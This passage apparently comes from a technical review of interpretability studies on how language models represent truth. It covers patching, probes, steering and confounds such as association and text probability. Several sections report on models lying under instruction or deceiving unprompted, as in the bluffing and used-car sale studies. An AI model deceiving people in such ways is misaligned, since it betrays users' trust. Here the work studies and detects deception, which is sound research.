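For the second row, Yang and colleagues calculated the average difference between the states for true and false statements separately under each prompt. The two directions were roughly parallel in the early layers, at right angles in the middle layers, and nearly opposite by the end. This happened across a wide range of the 156 lying prompts they tried. As they patched more of the most influential heads together, up to 30, the effects on the answer and on the rotation grew in step. Patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect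 on either. They conclude only that the rotation and the lie seem to have a common cause, not that the rotation causes the lie.

The patches used average outputs from the lying runs. An average over true and false statements contains no information about the particular statement, so it can carry the instruction to lie but not whether to answer "True" or "False". But patching in the average also removes whatever the head normally contributes about that statement, so a smaller gap between "True" and "False" could mean either that the model had begun to lie or that it had become less certain.

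*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) looked for the flip with sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into thousands of features. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average features under honest and lying prompts moved apart sharply between layers 10 and 16. In Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, the gap was largest at layer 21. Honest and neutral prompts gave nearly the same features, so honesty appears to be the default. But these averages combine true and false statements, so if the instruction only swapped the features for "true" and "false", a balanced average would stay the same. The gap is therefore better evidence of where the model represents the instruction than of where it inverts the truth. The study also did no patching to test what the features do.

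Together, the two contrasts suggest that the model first assesses the statement and then, in a separable step, reports or inverts that assessment. These steps seem to occur mostly at different positions. In the statement maps, information about the city reaches the country name in the middle layers, before the question appears. The honest and lying runs differ most at the boundary between the turns and just before the answer. The two steps overlap in layers, so the model doesn't finish one everywhere before starting the next.

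The patches from honest to lying runs are weaker evidence for this sequence than they look. The honest run concerned the same statement, so the 46 heads may have carried its finished answer into the lying run, which would restore correct answers even if the lying run had never assessed the statement. The experiments that removed components avoid this problem because they add no activations from another run. Huan and colleagues searched for the heads whose removal reduced lying most, adding one head to the set at a time. Zeroing 12 of the model's 1,024 heads together lowered its rate of wrong answers under a lying prompt to about the rate of ordinary mistakes. The model could still produce the right answer but had lost the step that replaced it with a wrong one.

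The two jobs can be "separable" in this sense and still share components. Pandey found that many of the same heads matter both for judging statements and for agreeing with a user's mistake, so one head might carry an assessment in one prompt and help override it in another.

A crossed patch, like the one Thavarasa and Sukumar made with their swapped rule, could separate the assessment from the answer more directly. Suppose the source run has a true statement and a lying prompt, and the receiving run has a false statement and an honest prompt. The model answers FALSE in both runs. Copying a state that holds only the truth value changes the receiving run's answer to TRUE, because the model now combines "true" with "be honest". Copying a state that holds only the instruction also changes the answer to TRUE, while copying a state that holds the answer leaves it at FALSE. The two ordinary contrasts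 could then show whether a state that changed the answer held the truth value or the instruction.

### How far instructed lying can stand for other falsehoods

Instructed lying is a reasonable proxy for cases where a model has the right answer available but gives another. Studying it reveals little about mistakes, where the model may have no correct assessment to invert. Yang and colleagues compared questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct usually answered correctly with questions it got wrong in at least eight of ten attempts. In the second group, the states for true and false answers were harder to separate and formed curved shapes that no single direction described well.

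The inverting step may also not be specific to dishonesty. The same researchers gave the model a puzzle in which Alice and Bob face each other across a table, and asked on which side Bob would see a plant. The direction that separated left from right rotated across the layers much as the truth direction did under an instruction to lie. Circuits found by patching between honest and lying prompts could therefore be part of a general ability to transform an answer.

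The evidence on sycophancy is mixed. Yang and colleagues saw a similar rotation when they told the model to agree with wrong opinions, but it was no larger than the rotation they got after shuffling the truth labels (p = 0.63). In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B with any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on sycophantic lies and on prompts that asked the model to play a dishonest person, where the user expected a false statement.

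Uninstructed lies matter most for safety, and they partly resemble instructed ones. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish honest answers, successful lies and failed lies by the paths that the model's internal states took through its layers. It was 90% accurate on instructed lying. On role-plays that gave the model a motive to deceive, such as a salesperson's commission, a classifier trained on instructed lying was 68% accurate, compared with 33% by chance.

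Jayabahu compared instructed deception with deception learned from rewards, using the game with the ally and the rival. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying a middle-layer state from an ally trial into a rival trial flipped at least 99% of the answers after reward training, but only 51% to 61% with an instruction. The rates were similar when Jayabahu compared models that played equally well, so the gap in Llama may not reflect a difference in mechanism. In Gemma-2-9B they were 100% after reward training and 95.5% with an instruction, and in Qwen2.5-14B both were 96%. However, the prompt states the secret bit, so the game doesn't require the model to assess a fact.

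Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, extended head patching to unprompted deception in four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They built five situations in which deception gives an advantage, including a bluffing card game and the sale of a used car with hidden defects. To find where a model commits to deception, they kept its reasoning up to a given sentence, sampled 50 continuations and counted how many ended in deception. They counted a sentence as a commitment if it raised this share by more than 30 percentage points.

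At those sentences, they copied head outputs from an honest continuation into the deceptive one and measured how much less likely the deceptive sentence became. They chose the heads using only the card game, selecting between 0.8% and 8.3% of each model's heads. Patching these heads lowered the deceptive sentence's probability by 46% to 75% on new rounds of the card game, and by 31% to 77% in the other four situations. Patching random heads, including ones from the same layers, usually lowered it by less than 15%, though in GPT-OSS-20B it fell by about 27%. Patching in outputs from unrelated deceptive texts also had less effect than patching in the honest ones.

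These controls show that the choice of heads matters and that patching in honest outputs has a larger effect than patching in arbitrary ones. They don't fully show that the heads encode a decision to deceive. The honest continuation is a different sentence, and copying its states might make any other wording less likely. A second deceptive sentence from the same point in the reasoning would be a better comparison, because only the wording would change. When the researchers steered one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, along an honest direction for the first 50 tokens and then let it continue freely, deception fell from 63% to 52%, a much smaller effect than the patches had on single sentences.

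## Whether the located states hold truth or something that goes with it

Copying a hidden state from the Toronto statement into the Chicago statement moves everything the state contains. If the verdict changes, something in the state caused the change, but the patch can't show what. Researchers have therefore described very similar results in different ways. Marks and Tegmark hypothesise that the states at the end of a statement represent its truth. Du and colleagues used nearly the same procedure but describe the locations they found as storing factual knowledge. They look for truthfulness separately, as a direction in the hidden states.

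"Knowledge" describes the state at the city's position better than "truth" does, because the statement isn't finished yet. The state at the end of the statement could hold its truth or at least four other properties that change along with truth between the Chicago and Toronto statements.

| What the state might hold | Why it goes with truth here | What would separate it from truth |
|---|---|---|
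| Association between subject and object | Toronto and Canada belong together | Adding "not", which reverses truth but leaves the association |
| Probability of the text | "Canada" is likelier after Toronto | Negated statements, or likely and unlikely text that states no fact |
| Agreement with the context | Nothing in the prompt contradicts the facts | An earlier passage that places Chicago in Canada |
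| An answer in preparation | TRUE is the answer to a true statement | Statements that no question follows, or swapped labels |

### Association and the word "not"

Suppose the state at the full stop contained just two numbers, one for truth and one for association.

| Statement | Truth | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto is in Canada. | +1 | +1 |
| Chicago is in Canada. | −1 | −1 |
| Chicago is not in Canada. | +1 | −1 |
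| Toronto is not in Canada. | −1 | +1 |

In the first two statements the numbers always agree, so no experiment on plain statements can tell them apart. Vicidomini uses all four forms. Subtracting the false plain statement from the true one gives (2, 2), and doing the same for the negated statements gives (2, −2). The sum of these two differences is (4, 0), which contains only truth. Subtracting the second from the first gives (0, 4), which contains only association. (Vicidomini calls this the polarity direction.)

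Text probability behaves much like association here. Its correlation with truth also turns negative in negated statements, so negation helps to rule out both.

In a real model, either truth or association may be much more prominent than the other. If association dominates, the true–false differences for plain and negated statements point in nearly opposite directions. If the two are equally prominent, the differences are at right angles, and if truth dominates, they point in nearly the same direction. Marks and Tegmark saw all three arrangements in Llama-2-13B, where city statements and their negations separated in opposite directions in early layers, at right angles around layer 12, and in the same direction later. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model first computes something like "close association" and then a more abstract property. Layer 12 lies inside group (b), the band where patching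 the end of the statement changes the verdict, so a patch there probably transfers a good deal of both truth and association.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) also found both in Llama-2, using the four forms of the city statements. One direction separated the statements by truth, another by whether they would be true without the "not" (association in the table), and a third by whether they contained "not".

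The balance between truth and association depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, worked on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and worked on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They used a lenient standard, counting any AUC above 0.5 as a success. In the two-number example, a probe passes even if truth is only slightly more prominent than association, so a pass doesn't mean that association is absent.

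The result for Llama-2-7B is a reason for caution in interpreting patching maps. The model's map looks much like that of Llama-2-13B, so if Llama-2-7B's state at the full stop mostly represents association rather than truth, the map does not show this.

A crossed patch could test this directly. The source statement would be "The city of Toronto is not in Canada." and the receiving one "The city of Chicago is in Canada." Both are false, so the model should answer FALSE in both runs. Copying the state at the full stop would change the answer to TRUE if the state held only association, and would leave it at FALSE if the state held only truth. (The word "not" adds a token, so the researcher would have to match the two full stops by role instead of by position number.)

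### Shifting the states along one direction

Marks and Tegmark tested what the group (b) states contain by shifting them along a single direction instead of replacing them. They computed the direction by subtracting the average state for false statements from the average state for true ones, using statements about cities and their negations. Including the negations should largely cancel out association, as in the sum above. They then added this direction to the group (b) states while Llama-2 judged false translations, such as "fruta" as the Spanish word for "goat", and subtracted it for true translations.

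They calculated the effect the same way as recovery, but used the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) instead of the verdict score. An effect of 1 means the model judged false translations as it normally judges true ones. For the opposite shift, it means the model judged true translations as it normally judges false ones. These are the results for Llama-2-13B.

| Data used to find the direction | False to true | True to false |
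|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Cities only | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The first row is much better evidence than the patching map about what these states contain. A direction learned from cities contains nothing about Spanish vocabulary, but it moved the verdict on translations most of the way. It shouldn't have done so if the end of a statement held only a particular fact, such as the country a city is in. The result favours Marks and Tegmark's description of these states over "stored knowledge".

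The translation test doesn't rule out association, because all its statements were affirmative, and in affirmative translations truth and association agree. Negated translations would be a harder test. Adding a truth direction to "The Spanish word 'uno' does not mean 'one'." should make the model answer TRUE, while adding an association direction should leave the answer at FALSE, because it would only strengthen the apparent association between "uno" and "one".

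When probes were trained on number comparisons, adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" statements made the probes more accurate on translations but made the shift far less effective. One likely reason is that in Llama-2-13B, true and false statements separate in opposite directions for the two kinds of comparison, so much of the difference cancels and the shift is small. In Llama-2-70B, where they separate in a common direction, the same data gave effects of 0.66 and 1.03.

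The method used to find the direction also mattered. With the same city data, logistic regression gave effects of only 0.33 and 0.52 in Llama-2-13B, although its probes classified translations about as accurately. Logistic regression fits the boundary that best separates the two groups, and it may tilt the direction to avoid interference from other features.

The shifts may also be larger than the natural difference between true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark added the average difference at every group (b) state, and these additions accumulate in the residual stream, so shifts in seven successive layers could add up to seven times that difference. An effect near 1 therefore shows that the direction can control the verdict, but not that it does so at its normal strength.

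Adding and subtracting one vector also assumes that "true" and "false" are opposite ends of a single line. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* found that the directions for "is true" and "is false" are not exact opposites, and that they were less opposed under the better of its two probing methods. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that a direction specific to one kind of truth can steer a model better than a general one. On the answers where the model was already most confident, specific directions slightly strengthened its preference for the correct answer, while the general direction slightly weakened it.

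### The control with likely and unlikely text

The last row of the table casts some doubt on the claim that group (b) holds truth. To make this dataset, Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-13B write 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens, each ending with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. Such text, for example a question about the programming tool Django that breaks off with an unlikely token, isn't true or false in the relevant sense, so the direction should capture how expected the last token is.

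These directions detected truth poorly when used as probes. They worked on translations, where truth and text probability are closely correlated, but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. Llama-2 must therefore represent something about truth beyond how plausible the text is. Yet shifting states along the direction from likely text moved the verdict on translations by 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this control may have had such a strong effect because truth and probability are so closely correlated in translations, but they list the effect among the questions they could not answer.

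The model may use probability as evidence of truth. If an English word is unexpected after a Spanish one, it is probably the wrong translation, and later layers could use this. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found a similar effect in logic problems. It shifted states along a direction for plausibility while models judged whether arguments were valid, and along a direction for validity while they judged plausibility. Each shift strongly influenced the judgement being made in at least one layer of nearly every Qwen and Gemma model tested. A direction can therefore control a judgement without representing the property being judged.

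The shift might instead just damage the model's assessment. If it wiped out all information about the statement, P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) would be the same after every translation, and the two effects would add up to 1 whatever that value was. For instance, if the normal values were +0.8 and −0.8 and both became 0, each effect would be 0.5.

The two effects of the likely-text direction add up to 1.24 in Llama-2-13B and 0.95 (0.68 and 0.27) in Llama-2-70B, so damage could explain much of them. The effects of the direction from cities and negated cities add up to 1.82 in the 13B model and 1.76 in the 70B model, and wiping out the information cannot explain totals that high. Shifts of equal size in random directions would show how much damage to expect.

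### Directions that create their own effect

Patching along one direction can also change an output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. Suppose, for example, that a state has two numbers, and later layers use only the second, answering TRUE if it is above 0. The state is (1, 0) after a true statement and (−1, 0) after a false one, so the first number indicates whether the statement is true, but the model ignores it.

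Copying the whole state from the true run into the false run doesn't change the answer, because the second number stays at 0. Now suppose a researcher patches only along the diagonal, the direction that raises both numbers equally. The true state lies further along this diagonal, and moving the false state equally far along it adds (1, 1), which produces (0, 1). The second number is now 1, though it was 0 in both original runs, and the model answers TRUE. The researcher could easily conclude that the diagonal represents whether the statement is true.

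Makelov and colleagues found a real case of the illusion on the task with two names, in an MLP layer that contributes very little to the answer. They consider directions in the residual stream less prone to it. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition would also classify intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attribute the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

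Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a way to check for such effects without settling that dispute. They prove that if a researcher splits a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the example, the diagonal patch raises the second number by 1 and patching the remainder of the state would lower it by 1, so patching the whole state has no effect.

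Patching a direction trained to change the output as much as possible can move the output much further than patching the whole state. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one such direction in the last state before the output moved a judgement about film reviews three times as far as patching the whole state. Training the direction to match the effect of changing the whole input instead removed most of the excess.

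Marks and Tegmark's direction has some protection against the illusion because they didn't train it on the model's output. It is the difference between the average states for true and false statements, so it has no component along any number whose average is the same for both. In the example, the direction would be (2, 0), and shifting along it would do nothing. An oversized shift could still have unusual effects in later layers.

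The natural check is to copy all the group (b) states from a true translation into a false one and compare the effect with the shift's. This check matters most for Llama-2-70B, because patching the full stop alone had no clear effect on translations, while the shift moved the model's verdict most of the way.

### Statements without a question

Marks and Tegmark's plots showed a clear separation between true and false statements in the state at the full stop, even when the model saw only the statement, with no solved examples or question. The model had no reason to expect a question in that case, which suggests that the state holds more than an answer in preparation.

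The shifting directions also appear to come from bare statements. This connects the two experiments, since a direction that is present without a question also changes the model's verdict when there is one. This is fairly strong evidence that the model does more than prepare a label.

With the full prompt, the state might still hold a label alongside the truth value. A test would be to have the examples in the source run mark true statements FALSE and false ones TRUE, while the receiving run uses the normal labels. Copying the state at the full stop of a true statement into a false one would then produce TRUE if the state held the truth value and FALSE if it held the label.

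### Truth and what the text has already said

A statement can agree with the text before it and still be false. Marks and Tegmark's bare statements had no earlier text to agree with, so such agreement can't explain why the model's states for true and false statements separated. In longer texts, the direction that separates them might still respond to both truth and agreement with context.

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested this by measuring how much the output of truth probes changed when premises came before a proposed answer to a short science question. One question was whether New York has its shortest days in December or June, and the premises were that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there. For one Llama-2-7B probe trained without premises, the average probability of truth was 0.50 with no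 premises, 0.78 when the premises supported the answer, and 0.24 when they contradicted it.

Some of this shift in the probe's output had little to do with the facts. The probability still rose to 0.59 when the prompt called the supporting premises incorrect. The label may have had no effect because the model already represented the premises as true, or the related words alone may have raised the probability. Replacing the premises with random characters shifted the output about as much on average as the real premises did, though not necessarily in the right direction. Probes trained with premises present were about half as sensitive to such irrelevant text.

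Schouten and colleagues then changed the states directly in Llama-2-13B. Each premise ended with a statement that it was correct. In layers 8 to 14, they shifted the states at "correct" and the following full stop along a truth direction, away from truth. Measured along the same direction, the probability of answers that the premises supported fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability of answers that they contradicted rose. The position of one sentence along a truth direction therefore partly determines the position of a later, related sentence.

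This effect is much smaller than the one on translations. The model still had access to the words of the premises, and it may have been able to answer without them. Because the shift targeted the word "correct", it may also have changed what the text seemed to assert about the premise rather than the model's own assessment of it.

Role-play can more sharply separate what a conversation treats as true from what is factually true. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) replayed conversations to a model, including one in which the model began to describe the spiritual power of chakras. Its representations of general facts stayed roughly the same, but on questions about the conversation's subject they reversed, and the factual answers moved to the non-factual side. For these questions, the direction seems to have followed what the conversation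 treated as true.

In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured the difference between a model's internal states for true and false answers, with and without a supporting passage. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two differences were nearly at right angles in early layers and most similar around layer 15. Passages that contradicted the model's stored knowledge changed the direction of this difference more than passages that agreed with it. The prompts told the model which answer to give, and the researchers measured its state just before it answered, so the results could partly reflect the answer it was about to give.

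Patching could show whether context changes the state at the full stop in a way that affects the verdict. Both runs would contain the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada.", but only the source run would begin with a story that places Chicago there. If copying the state at the full stop from the source run changed the receiving run's answer to TRUE, that state would have to reflect the story, since the facts about Chicago are the same in both runs.

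### Signals from the question and from the answer itself

A signal that predicts truth well may still not come from comparing two parts of a statement. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied probes that detect whether a model has answered a question correctly. For a question about the capital of South Carolina, the probe read the model's state at or near the word "Columbia" in its answer. The researchers then blocked attention from all later tokens to the key words of the question.

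Luo and colleagues called cases question-anchored if blocking changed the probe's prediction, and answer-anchored if the probe's probability stayed nearly the same. They found both kinds in 12 models and four datasets. The difference under blocking is partly built into these definitions, so their additional tests matter more.

When Luo and colleagues replaced the key words of the question with those of another question, predictions flipped much more often in the question-anchored group than in the answer-anchored group. When they removed the question and ran the model on its answer alone, predictions in the answer-anchored group hardly changed. Models were also more accurate on question-anchored cases, which tended to involve better-known people and places. They conclude that the signal depends on the question when the model knows the fact, and on patterns in its own answer when it doesn't.

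An answer-anchored signal remains when the question is removed, so it can't come from comparing the answer with the question. It could reflect how specific the answer is or how confidently the model phrased it. These experiments measured the probe's output, not the model's own judgments, so it's unclear whether the model uses either signal when it judges a statement.

The patching maps have the opposite limitation. They would miss a signal that came from "Canada" alone, because it would be the same in the Chicago and Toronto runs. The city statements are also about large, well-known cities, and Luo and colleagues' results suggest that models rely mostly on the comparison for these.

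### When the wording becomes unfamiliar

If truth signals depend on text looking familiar, they should weaken when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found this weakening in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They added typos and stray punctuation to true and false statements, reordered the words to resemble Yoda's speech, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so the weakening wasn't merely the result of using probes trained on normal text.

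In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes had an AUC of at least 0.96 on the original simple statements, but the AUC fell as the altered text became less probable. Across models, the decline was steepest in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and almost absent in Gemma-3-4B.

Haller and colleagues conclude that models rely on superficial resemblance to their training data, but this doesn't show that the states hold familiarity instead of truth. A model that can't recognise a misspelt city can't recall its country, so it has no truth value to represent. The model's own true-or-false answers also got worse, and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the decline was steeper than for the probes (standardised slope of −0.64, compared with −0.43 and −0.46). We would expect this if the model had become worse at assessing the statements.

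Text probability alone also explains two of the changes poorly. Translation reduced the AUC considerably without making the text measurably less probable. Adding "not" changed neither the AUC of the more flexible, non-linear probe nor the average probability of the text. A patching map made with ordinary sentences may therefore describe how a model processes familiar wording, and the band at the full stop could be weaker or absent when the same facts are worded unusually.

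### How a truth signal could arise without a concept of truth

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, ask why models would learn to separate true from false statements. They propose that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that detects an error can better predict the rest of the text. In a set of news articles with labelled events, two events from the same article were both labelled as certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict.

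One test of the idea used a very small transformer with one attention layer and no MLP. Each training text contained a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as a country and its capital followed by a person and a nationality. In 99% of the texts both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. Nothing in the data marked a text as true or false. When there are very many possible attributes, information about which kind of text it is would reduce the model's average loss on the second attribute by only about 0.08 bits.

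The model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training batches, and after about 7,500 batches its states began to separate true texts from false ones. At the same time, it became less confident in the correct second attribute when the first was wrong. The separation also appeared when 99.9% of the texts were correct, but not when all of them were correct.

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how this happens in a simplified version of the model. The subject adds the attribute that the model has stored for it and subtracts itself. The attribute adds the subject it belongs to and subtracts itself. For a correct pair, these four contributions cancel. If each has size 1, their sum has length 0, compared with 2 for a wrong pair. Normalisation then scales the whole state, which also contains other terms, to a fixed length. The state is shorter after a correct pair, so the signal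 for the next attribute comes out stronger and the model is more confident.

In this model, "truth" means only that an attribute is the one that usually appears with its subject in the training data. The mechanism detects whether the subject and attribute match, which is the association candidate, and the data contain no negations that could separate association from truth. Such a signal would produce a group (b) on a patching map. It would also connect truth with context, because the model uses it to predict whether the next claim in the same text will be correct.

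The model is far too simple to show how Llama or Gemma judges statements, and Ravfogel and colleagues present it as only one possible mechanism. Its prediction about context held in Llama-3-8B. After two false sentences about the languages people speak, the correct language in a third sentence was about 4.6 times less likely than after two true ones. Shifting the states in layer 11 towards truth tended to make the correct language more likely again, even with the false sentences still in the prompt.
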